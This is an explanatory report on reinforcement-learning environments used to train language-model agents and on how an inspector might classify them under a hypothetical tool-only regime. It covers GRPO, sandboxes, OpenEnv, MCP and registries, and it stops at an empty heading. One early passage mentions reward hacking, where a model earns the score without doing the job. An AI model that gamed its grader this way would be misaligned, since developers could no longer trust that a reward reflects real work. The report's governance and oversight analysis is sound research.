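# Inspecting Reinforcement-Learning Environments and Sandboxes for Evidence of Agent Training

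## What a reinforcement-learning environment is and why one might be inspected

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers call the software in which the attempts take place an environment. For a chess program, the environment is a board and the rules. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, it may be a copy of a software project, an imitation of a shopping site, or a spreadsheet of sales figures.

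AI developers use reinforcement-learning environments to train agents, which are systems that carry out work over many steps without a person directing each one. An environment is software, so an outsider with access could read it, count its tasks and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file. Environments could therefore provide evidence about what a developer has been training. No inspection regime uses them this way today, but several writers have proposed limits on general and autonomous AI, and an inspector (a regulator, a treaty body or a hired auditor) would need to check whether developers comply.

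### How the training loop works

A language model consists mainly of a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how likely each possible next word is given the text so far. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict large amounts of existing text. At that stage the model can continue a document, including one that contains code, but developers have not yet rewarded it for completing tasks.

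Reinforcement learning usually comes after this. In a January 2026 article for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe how it works. The model receives a task and a set of actions it can take, and makes an attempt. A grader then scores the attempt. The grader is typically automatic, such as a software test or a second language model that marks the attempt against a list of criteria. The scores determine how the model's weights change. One complete attempt, from the first prompt to the final score, is called a rollout.

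A single score says little about which behaviour to encourage, so a common family of methods compares several rollouts of the same task. In one widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the size and direction of the change depend on a quantity called the advantage:

advantage of a rollout = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, succeeding twice (score 1) and failing six times (score 0). The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the words and actions in the successes more probable and those in the failures less probable. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, no score differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

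This is why suppliers work hard to get the difficulty right. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One thought a task might be ready to discard once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. Because a task is useful only to models within a limited range of ability, its difficulty gives an inspector a rough hint about which generation of model its builders had in mind.

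The loop also does not require anyone to show the model how to do the work. When a grader checks the outcome, the model has to find the steps itself, and it may find unwelcome ones. Interviewees named reward hacking, in which a model earns the score without doing the job, as a leading concern. An environment's files are therefore better evidence of what a developer rewarded than of what the model learned.

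### One software-repair task, taken apart

Software repair is one of the most common kinds of task, and it has all the usual parts. In an invented example, a small open-source library for handling dates crashes whenever someone enters 29 February.

The *prompt* is the text the model receives, here a report of the crash and an instruction to fix it. The *starting state* is the library's files at one commit (a saved version in the project's history), just before the human maintainers fixed the bug. The *tools* are the actions the model can take, such as running a command or editing a file. The *harness* is the program that connects the model to its tools. It passes the prompt to the model, picks out the command in the model's reply, has it executed, and returns the output, repeating the cycle until the model stops or runs out of turns.

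The commands run in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer where a mistaken deletion harms nothing of value. Developers often start sandboxes from a container image, a packaged file system with start-up settings, because they need many identical copies and one image can produce any number of them. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the infrastructure behind the Chinese Kimi models can run more than 10,000 instances at once, and that another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

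The last part is the *grader*, which in this case runs the library's own tests. The tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and the tests that already passed must still pass. Builders can also use these tests to check the task itself. In SWE-rebench, a public collection of repair tasks that Kourabi and Patel describe, a task is valid only if at least one test fails before the maintainers' fix, every such test passes after it, and the fix breaks nothing that worked before.

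In a typical rollout, the model might reproduce the crash, change a line, run the tests, find that the change has broken something else, and try again. Each edit alters the files that the next action works on. Here, an agentic environment means one that rewards a model for acting over several steps on a state that its actions change. A mathematics problem with a known answer, by contrast, needs a prompt and a grader but usually no tools or sandbox.

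People in the industry disagree about what "environment" means. In the older academic usage, as Barber and Denain explain, an environment includes the reward, the range of starting states and the way actions change the state, while a "task" is just one starting state. Some suppliers use "environment" for a single container with one task in it, and others for a whole collection of containers. The definition affects any count of environments. An imitation of Excel may support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment more often holds only one, so one developer could truthfully report one environment while another with the same amount of training material reports five hundred.

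In this report, an environment is the software a model acts in during reinforcement learning. It defines the available actions, the state they change and the score returned. A task is one assignment within an environment, with a prompt, a starting state and a grader. A taskset is a stored or published collection of tasks in a common format.

### Who makes environments, and at what price

Much of this market is secret. The fullest public account of it, by Barber and Denain, relies on what 18 people at environment startups, leading AI developers and newer, smaller laboratories were willing to tell. They found four kinds of environment maker. Specialized startups are the most visible; Kourabi and Patel count more than 35, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Older data companies such as Surge and Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labelled examples, now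 sell environments too. AI developers build their own, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Companies that own popular software are also forming partnerships with AI developers. These probably include work on tasks, but the terms are not public.

The first environments covered mathematics and coding. Coding is still in heavy demand, but the interviewees saw the fastest growth in office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records, and building pivot tables. They also expected tasks to become longer and span several applications. The prices they quoted vary widely.

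| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; rarely, $20,000 for complex software work | Barber and Denain |
| Replica of an ordinary website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality replica of a product like Slack | About $300,000, from one interviewee | Barber and Denain |
| Supply contract | Often six to seven figures per quarter | Barber and Denain |
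| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain |

Estimates of total spending are much less settled. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. An investor's analysis, Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, puts the company's actual spending with coding and computer-use suppliers in the tens of millions of dollars a year, growing three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still be less than $500 million. The two figures may be compatible, since one describes a plan and the other covers only some suppliers, but neither is audited, and Wing VC has a stake in the business. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reported in July that Wing VC was among the backers of a $40 million investment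 in one such supplier. The investment shows that investors are still interested in the business, but it can't be used to estimate the price of a task.

Purchases help an inspector because they leave an invoice, and often a second copy of the product, outside the developer's control. Kourabi and Patel also believe that Anthropic requires its suppliers to follow particular sandbox frameworks in most domains, which would make the deliveries easier to inspect in bulk. In-house work leaves no such outside records. The date of a purchase also doesn't establish when the product was used, because developers buy a website replica once and reuse it for later models.

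### Why anyone would want to inspect them

The case for looking inside these files depends on proposals that no government has adopted. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the danger lies in combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. He reasons that humans are effective because they have all three, and that a machine that matched them on all three could replace them wholesale and would escape their control. He would cap the computation used to train and run AI, and impose strict liability on developers whose systems combine the three properties at a high level. He calls what remains Tool AI. His examples, in a chapter published separately as *Engineering the future* (Keep The Future Human), include an auction-bidding bot, a small language model and AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go.

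Under Aguirre's scheme, an inspector would not establish a breach just by finding that a developer trained a model to act over many steps. AlphaGo, for example, learned partly by reinforcement learning over games of many moves. The inspector would also have to show breadth and competence, and breadth depends more on the whole collection of environments than on any single one.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency differently, into the range of actions open to a system, its intelligence and its goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. They hold that loss of human control requires all three, so removing one would prevent most of the danger. Their alternative, the "Scientist AI", has no goals and few available actions. One component proposes theories that explain the observed data, and another gives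 the probability that a candidate answer to a question is true. The design does not reward the system for bringing about any state of the world.

Their argument also gives the clearest reason to examine training environments. They say that a model trained only to predict text has no goals in their sense, and that it typically acquires them in later training, including reinforcement learning. If they are right, a grader is a written record of a preference that somebody tried to instil. But they concede that agents are useful and that narrow ones might operate safely. They also concede that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. An agent made this way needs no training environment, so inspecting environments would not reveal it.

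A third proposal comes closest to describing an inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty measures training, including reinforcement learning, in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models with more than 10²³. Anyone planning a permitted run of more than 10²² operations would have to report it beforehand and give inspectors access to all the training code and data, which would presumably include any environments. Developers could use any environments in smaller runs without telling anyone. Sixteen high-end chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations.

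The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, but exempts specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Verifying this part would rely mainly on people, through interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors placed inside organizations. The treaty targets superintelligence, meaning AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction, rather than agents as such. The paper acknowledges that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, create openings for authoritarian abuse and risk leaking secrets, and that the political will for it does not exist.

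The following chapters assume a *tool-only regime*, a hypothetical rule that allows narrow or non-agentic AI but forbids training general autonomous agents. None of the three proposals simply bans agents, and assuming this rule gives the inspector a definite job.

A serious argument against any such rule is that agents are already at work and people value what they do. inter.capital's *meet the father of claude*, a profile of Anthropic, puts the annualized revenue of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, at $2.5 billion by February 2026, up from $1 billion three months earlier. In March, The Information reported that Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic, credits AI agents with shortening its clinical trials. Aguirre replies that tools could deliver almost everything people want from AI, though he accepts that some cures would arrive later. The revenue figures don't disprove his claim, because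 they measure what customers buy, not what they would have managed without agents. But in the date-library example, much of the value comes from the model running the tests and trying again by itself. A tool that only suggested a patch would leave that work to the programmer, which is a disadvantage of allowing only tools.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring a model's degree of agency from its internal activity and setting limits that depend on how the model is used, which would keep some of the benefits of limited agents. The method still needs testing. Because it examines the finished model, it would complement a reading of the training files more than replace it.

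### The inspector's question

Suppose a developer hands over a disk containing the date library, the sandbox settings, the grader and twenty thousand similar tasks. The inspector can run these files to prove that somebody built software that rewards a model for repairing programs over many steps, and can show exactly which results earn the reward. But the files alone are not proof that any model ever trained on them. Even the seller may not know whether one did. When Barber and Denain asked one founder how much customers used his company's products for reinforcement learning and how much for collecting model solutions, he thought it would be "pretty hard to answer".

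A disk that contains only algebra problems is even harder to interpret, because an honest maker of tools and an agent developer withholding its other disks would both hand it over. The inspector has to ask whether the declared files are what the developer says they are, and whether the developer has left any out.

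## Which features make an environment agentic

Inspectors need to know which environments count as agentic before they can ask whether a developer has declared them all. So far, an environment has counted as agentic if the model acts over several steps and its actions change the state it works on. Other writers would add tools, network access, effects outside the conversation, hidden information or long tasks. The law offers little help. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found only one governance framework written specifically for agentic AI, which Singapore released in January 2026. The framework states that there is no agreed definition of an agent and lists only common features, such as planning and acting with some independence over multiple steps.

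### The decision process behind the code

Researchers usually describe these environments as *partially observable Markov decision processes*. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and "partially observable" means the model sees only part of the state. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the process eight parts, written (S, A, O, P, E, r, μ, γ). In the date-library repair from the previous chapter, these parts would be as follows.

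| Symbol | Meaning | In the date-library repair |
|---|---|---|
| S | All possible states | Everything the sandbox's files and running programs could contain |
| A | All possible actions | Any command or file edit |
| O | All possible observations | Any text the harness could return |
| P | How likely each next state is, given the state and action | What a command does to the files |
| E | What the model observes in a given state | The output of one command, not the whole disk |
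| r | The reward for an action in a state | The result of the final tests |
| μ | How likely each starting state is | The library just before the human fix |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | How much a reward shrinks with each turn of delay |

At each turn the model receives an observation and chooses an action in the light of everything it has seen and done so far. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is often zero until the end. Over T turns, training tries to maximize the expected value of

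r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹rᵀ₋₁

where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second, and so on.

A maths question that the model answers only once has T = 1, so every term after r₀ disappears and the discount factor has no effect. P no longer matters because the model takes no action after answering, and E hides nothing because the model sees the whole prompt. This leaves only a prompt, an answer and a score. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls this a degenerate decision process and uses the contrast to distinguish agentic training from earlier methods. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) equates agentic tasks with interactive decisions over many turns.

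Counting turns requires care because training programs divide the same rollout into actions in different ways. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open-source library of environments, describes three. One maths answer takes thousands of steps if each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, but only one if the complete response is an action. Many developers who use GRPO treat a whole interaction, including tool calls, as a single action, so even a long web session counts as one step. An inspector should therefore count how often the environment replies and lets the model act again, however the algorithm divides the rollout.

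The discount factor is usually set in the training settings, not in the environment, and it can change what the model learns. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to find a hidden number between 1 and 50, with a hint of "higher" or "lower" after each guess. Lower discount factors pushed the model towards halving the range each time, which is the fastest method. An inspector with only the environment would know that the model could win, but not how strongly training favoured winning quickly.

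### Seven features and where they appear

*Several turns* are the easiest feature to find. In a GEM environment, `reset()` starts a rollout, and `step()` takes the model's action and returns an observation, a reward and a signal for whether the rollout is over. If `step()` always ends the rollout on its first call, the model can't respond to the results of its action. But a model can hold a long conversation without changing anything, and a single-turn environment can still train part of an agent's job. NVIDIA's *environment list*, which has more than 100 entries, includes one that scores a single tool call by comparing its arguments, using material from software work, search and conversation. A developer could teach a good deal of agent work this way, one decision at a time.

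*Tools* appear in the files as a list of functions with names, descriptions and arguments. They let a model look things up or change things, which it can't do by writing prose alone. But access to a simple tool such as a calculator hardly makes a system an agent. A model can also act without tools. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Wordle in which a program holds a secret five-letter word and comments on each letter of a guess, for up to six guesses. The model only types words, yet every guess moves the game forward. Zhang, Geng and colleagues distinguish text, which leaves the environment as it was, from actions, which query or change it. A Wordle guess is written as text but works as an action, so the inspector has to read what `step()` does with the text as well as the list of tools.

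When *state persists between actions*, early mistakes and early progress affect what the model can do later. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA software that keeps one Python session open throughout a rollout, so a variable defined in one step remains available in the next. This criterion is easy to meet, since even a number saved from a sum is enough. A search tool over a fixed set of documents does not meet it, because queries don't change the documents, even though a model could use the tool for a long investigation.

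*Network access* is a setting on the sandbox. ProRL Agent's `network none` option cuts a container off from outside. Access matters most when the model can also run commands. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, gave models a nearly bare virtual computer with an internet connection. To answer a chemistry question, one model installed Java and a program that converts the names of compounds into molecular structures. A list of the environment's tools would not have shown that the model could do this. However, some containers go online only to install routine software, and an offline replica of a shopping site can still train a web agent.

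*Side effects outside the conversation* come closest to the everyday idea of acting. NVIDIA's *About Workplace Assistant* describes a simulated office with databases for e-mail, calendars, analytics, projects and customers. Each rollout gets its own copies, so an e-mail sent in one doesn't affect another. The grader checks the final state of the databases, according to NVIDIA's *Real-World Environment*. A grader that examines files or databases instead of the model's last message is a good sign of this feature but not conclusive, since Cheng and colleagues had models save their answers to multiple-choice questions in a text file. Looking for such a grader also misses research agents, whose only output may be an answer.

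To find *partial observation*, an inspector can compare what the program stores with what it shows the model. Wordle, for example, stores the secret word but shows only the feedback on each guess. Hidden information suggests an agentic environment if the model's actions can uncover more of it, because the model then has to investigate before it commits to an answer. An algebra problem's hidden answer key doesn't meet this condition. An inspector who looked only for partial observation would miss Go, which hides nothing from its players but still requires long sequences of planned moves.

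Generous limits on turns, tokens or time are a sign of a *long horizon*. Software tasks often involve dozens of turns and tens of thousands of tokens, which gives a model more chances to plan, fail and recover. But a model may stop well short of the limits. Cheng and colleagues allowed 100 turns, and after training their smaller model used seven on average. The length of a task is also weak evidence of how consequential it is. NVIDIA's office tasks stop after six tool-calling steps, while the environments that Liu and colleagues call long-horizon are games such as Sudoku.

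### Six cases and three possible rules

The table applies the seven features to six environments. "Yes" counts as 1, and "depends" counts as ½ because the answer varies with the set-up. The calendar case is based on NVIDIA's imitation office. The marks and the scoring are illustrations, not an established method.

| Environment | Several turns | Tools | Persistent state | Network | Side effects | Partial observation | Long horizon | Score |
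|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn maths answer | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Maths with a Python tool | Yes | Yes | Depends | No | No | No | No | 2½ |
| Wordle | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | 3 |
| Research question on the live web | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | Yes | Depends | 5 |
| Calendar scheduling | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| Repairing a code repository | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6½ |

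A rule that classed an environment as agentic if it had any one of the seven features would flag everything except the single-turn answer. It would be hard to evade, but inspectors would spend much of their time on word games and calculators. A rule that required all seven would flag only repository repair with the network switched on, so a developer could evade it by switching the network off.

The graded score avoids both extremes but hides the differences a regulator would most want to know about. Web research and calendar scheduling get the same score, although web research only reads information and calendar scheduling changes records. Wordle scores higher than maths with Python, even though maths with Python is closer to paid work. Weighting the features could correct this, but someone would have to justify the weights.

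Scoring also depends on who does it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), three researchers read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a framework for making agents. They rated five attributes at three levels each, including the actions available and the limits on the environment. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, overall agreement was 0.64. Agreement was 0.60 for the environment but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools or bring in other frameworks. These were finished applications, not training environments, but an inspector would face much the same difficulty. Judging how much an environment's tools allow may be among the hardest of the seven questions, even though checking whether it has tools sounds like the simplest.

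*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) classifies systems using a threshold and a scale. To count as an agent, a system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of the environment's state. Systems that meet all three conditions are then graded on dimensions such as autonomy and coherence over time. A similar arrangement would suit environments. The threshold could be the two-part definition (several turns and a state that the model's actions change), and the inspector could record the other five features without adding them into a single score.

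Wordle would pass that threshold, but this is not a serious problem, because the tool-only regime forbids only *general* autonomous agents, and a word game is narrow, like other games or a robot controller. Web research is harder to classify. If the model works in a browser, each click changes the current page, so the environment qualifies. If it sends queries to a fixed index, only the transcript changes. Treating the transcript as state would include research agents, but also every ordinary multi-turn chat. For a regime aimed at capable general agents, missing research agents is probably a worse mistake than including some chats, so the inspector could count a growing transcript as state wherever the model chooses what to look up.

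Developers' labels can't replace inspecting the environment itself. NVIDIA's catalogue lists a competition-maths environment with calculator tools under "Math & Science", but one that combines school maths and a calculator with Wikipedia search under "Agentic / Tool Use". The same catalogue has an environment with "agentic" in its name that tests single-turn instruction following. In OpenEnv's *Environments*, another public catalogue, the description of the web-search environment mentions "configurable grids", a phrase that also appears in the entry for the game Snake.

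### Which kinds of agency the files can show

Scholars of AI governance usually grade the finished system, and only some of the properties they grade leave evidence in its training environments. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction. *Efficacy* is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. *Goal complexity* is how far a system can break down and balance objectives, and *generality* is the range of tasks it can handle.

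| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy, so that dimension alone would not help a tool-only regime tell them apart.

Environments reveal efficacy better than any other dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its surroundings and tools, and an environment's files list both. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a system in a simulated environment at most 3 for efficacy, even if it has comprehensive control there. Most training sandboxes are simulations, so a literal score would understate what the same skills could do on live systems. An inspector would learn more by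 asking what the sandbox imitates.

The files show goal complexity in part. The date library's grader, for example, requires both a repair and no new damage. Generality is visible only across a whole collection of environments, and even a collection can't fully show it, because how well skills carry over between tasks is a property of the trained model.

Of these features, autonomy leaves the least evidence in an environment. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They separate it from agency, which depends on what the agent can do. For example, a system that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. Nobody can approve every step of thousands of training rollouts, so environments generally run unattended even if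 the eventual product will ask permission before each click.

Boddy and Joseph propose measuring three dimensions that are internal to the model. *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps its preferences from task to task. *Independent operation* is how readily it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification, and *goal persistence* is how much it tends to try new approaches when it meets obstacles. An environment can encourage these traits. If commands often fail and the grader rewards only finished work, persistence probably earns more reward, but only tests of the model can show whether it became more persistent.

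### Ordinary questions inside a sandbox

A January 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues separates the task from its surroundings more cleanly than any of these classifications. They wanted to know whether a model could learn to use a computer from material unrelated to computers. Their training tasks, which they describe as non-agentic, were questions about encyclopedia entries, fiction, news, exams and similar texts. Some were multiple-choice, and others required a short piece of writing.

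In one version of the training, called LLM-in-Sandbox-RL, the researchers put the texts into files on a virtual computer, sometimes among irrelevant files. The model had three tools, for running commands, editing files and declaring itself finished. It had to find the relevant text and save its answer in a set place. Simple rules scored the answer, regardless of how the model reached it. As a control, the researchers trained the same models on the same kind of tasks without a computer.

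They used two open Qwen models, one with 4 billion weights and a stronger coding model with 30 billion. The training was small, with about 9,600 rollouts for the 4-billion model and about 3,200 for the 30-billion model, at 64 rollouts per step. The table gives percentage scores on tests where the models could use the virtual computer.

| Model and test | Before training | After text-only training | After sandbox training |
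|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, mathematics | 32.5 | 33.1 | 53.3 |
| 4 billion, chemistry | 49.3 | 50.4 | 63.3 |
| 4 billion, long documents | 10.5 | 14.1 | 17.6 |
| 4 billion, software repair | 11.2 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 30 billion, mathematics | 41.5 | 40.9 | 42.7 |
| 30 billion, chemistry | 54.0 | 57.1 | 56.7 |
| 30 billion, long documents | 23.9 | 21.9 | 36.1 |
| 30 billion, software repair | 45.0 | 47.6 | 48.0 |

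The training put ordinary tasks inside a sandbox and taught the weaker model to work there. Before training, that model scored lower at mathematics with the sandbox's computer (32.5) than without it (46.0). Afterwards it scored slightly higher with the computer (53.3 against 51.0). The stronger model could already use one and gained much less, except on long documents.

Training in the sandbox hardly changed scores on software repair, the most plainly agentic of the tests. The 4-billion-parameter model scored the same after either kind of training, and the 30-billion-parameter model's scores differed by 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500.

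The models' behaviour is also weaker evidence than the per-turn shares suggest. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of turns that involved handling files rose from 2.9 to 7.3 percent with training, and the share that involved computation rose from 2.9 to 7.2 percent. But the average rollout shrank from 23.7 turns to 7.0. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 0.7 file operations per task before training and 0.5 after it. The model seems mainly to have taken fewer aimless turns, which is a real improvement but not the same as using the computer more.

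In a further comparison using only the 4-billion-parameter model, sandbox training on mathematics problems raised the software-repair score from 11.2 to 15.2, and training on actual software tasks raised it to 17.4. When the researchers kept the sandbox but put the reading material in the prompt, the model scored 16.2, compared with 12.8 when they put the material in files. The mathematics training had no text-only control, so the sandbox's share of that gain is unknown. Forcing the model to explore more did not make it better at software repair.

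For the inspector, the two versions of the training matter more than any single score. The same collection of reading questions could be used in either one. In the text-only version, the model answers once and stops. In the sandbox version, it acts over several turns on files it can change, which passes the threshold for an agentic environment even though every question is still about a novel or a news story. An inspector therefore can't tell from the tasks alone whether an environment is agentic, and can't clear a taskset that ships without tools until the developer shows which harness and sandbox it ran with.

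Even a correct classification of an environment gives only limited information about the model. Text-only training, which none of the rules above would flag, raised the software-repair scores by 1.6 and 2.6 points, or 8 and 13 problems out of 500. These gains could be partly due to chance, but they were almost as large as those from training in the sandbox.

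## Reading environment interfaces and registries

An inspector has to find the questions, harness and sandbox in a developer's files, because the same questions can train either an agent or a text-only model depending on the other two. Public interfaces make the search easier because they standardize the names of the functions that start a task, carry out an action and return a score. Registries distribute environments in these formats, with names and version numbers that an inspector can look up.

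### From Gym to OpenEnv

Many of today's interfaces follow the pattern of Gym, a library that OpenAI released in 2016. Gym already had the `reset()` and `step()` functions that GEM uses, and a value called `done` that becomes true once the rollout is over. Gymnasium, Gym's maintained successor, replaces `done` with two values so that a program can distinguish a finished task from one that ran out of time. In both libraries, each environment is supposed to declare its possible actions. CartPole, a classic exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, has two, and an inspector can read that number in the code.

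OpenEnv adapts this pattern to language models. Its *Concepts* explains that the environment usually runs on a server, which the training program contacts through a client. The client sends each of the model's actions to the server with `step()`, and the server carries it out and returns the result. The client can also call `state()` to get what the server has recorded so far.

Each environment's author defines what an action, an observation and the state may contain. In the documentation's example, an action is a command and its arguments, an observation is some output and an indicator of success, and the state is a history. These definitions are all in one short file, so an inspector could compare hundreds of environments quickly.

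Nearly identical action definitions can hide large differences between environments. In OpenEnv, the Wordle environment's action has a single text field for the guess, and the coding environment's example action has a single text field for a program to run. The second gives the model far more power, so reading the definitions can't replace reading `step()`.

### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

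The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way for AI applications to find and call tools. On request, an MCP server lists and describes its tools. OpenEnv uses MCP to give the model access only to the tools, and not to the `reset()`, `step()` and `state()` controls that the training program calls. Developers write each tool as an ordinary Python function, and the software generates its description from the function's code and comments. During training, every tool call passes through `step()`, so the training program can count and reward it.

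Asking for the tool list is probably the fastest check an inspector could run, but it would miss many environments. In mid-2026 only a handful of OpenEnv environments used MCP. Most, including the one for web browsers, had their own action types, so an inspector who relied on the tool list would overlook the browser environment, which plainly trains web agents.

The tool list can also differ from the one the model trained with. OpenEnv's *Simulation vs Production Mode* describes running the same environment in simulation mode, for training and evaluation, or in production mode, which offers the tools to live users without rewards. Developers can register different tools for each mode, so the inspector has to query the environment in simulation mode. Even then, a working `reset()` address shows only that the server can run rollouts, not that it ran them for training, since evaluation uses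 the same address.

Every OpenEnv package should come with a manifest, a short file that describes the package. The documented format has fields for a version, a description, the action and observation types, and a default container image, but actual manifests can contain much less. sergiopaniego's *echo_env / openenv.yaml* is 97 bytes long and gives only the format version, name, type, runtime, entry point and network port, with nothing about tools or rewards. yadnyeshkolte's *api-debug-env / openenv.yaml* lists its tasks and allows up to 15 steps for the easiest one, repairing a faulty payment program. A step limit like that is good evidence of a multi-turn task, but manifests don't have to include one.

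OpenEnv currently computes rewards inside the environment, but in June, Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) announced plans to let developers define rewards in other libraries. An inspector might then receive a complete OpenEnv package that contains no grader.

The same announcement put a committee in charge of OpenEnv. By August, OpenEnv listed Hugging Face, Meta's PyTorch team, NVIDIA, Microsoft and the environment suppliers Mercor and Fleet AI among its members. The project's documentation still called OpenEnv experimental that month and warned that the interface might change. On 22 October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), an industry body that also hosts MCP, announced that Hugging Face was contributing OpenEnv to it. The foundation describes its governance as vendor-neutral.

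Even a settled interface would not show how hard the tasks are. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), written by the project's maintainers, describes a calendar environment from the data company Turing. Agents succeeded about 90 percent of the time when the task named the exact calendar, and about 40 percent when it described the calendar in ordinary language. An inspector who reads only the interface would miss this difference, because it was in the wording of the prompts.

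### Taskset, harness and runtime

Prime Intellect, a company that makes open-source training tools, maintains a Python library called verifiers. Its July 2026 announcement, *verifiers v1*, divides an environment into three parts. The *taskset* contains the data, the scoring and any special tools. The *harness* may be a single model call or a full coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex. The *runtime* is normally a sandbox, but developers can run small tests in an ordinary process on their own machine. Any taskset can run with any compatible harness in any runtime.

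The announcement's example taskset contains 100 sums, such as "What is 3 + 3?", and gives one point for an exact answer. A developer can run it with the "null" harness, which has no tools, or with Kimi Code, a coding agent. The taskset's files are the same in both cases.

The run configuration changes. This text file of about a dozen lines names the model, the taskset and the harness, including the harness's version. An inspector may learn more from it than from the taskset because it shows which parts were used together. It can also change the reward, since by October Prime Intellect let developers use the configuration to replace a taskset's scoring function without editing the taskset's code. A perfect copy of the taskset would therefore not prove which behaviour a particular run rewarded.

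For each rollout, the library also writes a *trace* containing the messages, the rewards and a hash of the task's data. A trace whose hash matches a declared task's links that task to an actual attempt, which the taskset alone cannot do.

Labels in the code are a poor substitute for these records. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-3 model with an earlier version of the library, which built complex environments from simpler ones with names such as `MultiTurnEnv`, `ToolEnv` and `SandboxEnv`. An inspector can't reliably sort environments by these names, because the model's programming environment builds on all three even though its tasks are single-turn coding problems. That environment uses a sandbox to test the finished answer, and the model does not work inside it.

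### Environments as versioned packages

Prime Intellect opened a registry in August 2025, which its *Environments Hub* (2025) presents as an open alternative to the closed tools of large laboratories. Each environment is distributed as a Python package, with a file listing the other packages it needs. Old versions remain available after an author uploads a new one, so an inspector who knows that a developer used version 0.1.5 of `alphabet-sort`, for example, can install that version and read its grader. *Exploring Environments Hub* (2025), a tutorial on training a small model in this environment, explains that the grader's score is the similarity between the model's list and the correct one, raised to the fourth power to favour precision.

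Declared dependencies can also reveal what an environment is for. Prime Intellect's *Create & Upload Environment* uses an example that depends on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An environment with that dependency very likely involves an agent that uses tools. According to the guide, the finished package omits the link to a dependency if the author puts it in the wrong section of the file, so the inspector should ask for the source folder as well as the package. Authors can make an environment private, so a search of the public registry can't show everything a developer has stored there.

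The version of the underlying library matters too, because the library changes quickly. The release history in Brown's *verifiers 0.4.1* (2026) runs from version 0.2.0 on 10 July to 0.4.1 on 3 November, with more than a dozen development releases on that last day. A declaration that gave only the environment's version would omit much of the code that ran it.

### What 365,000 tasks look like

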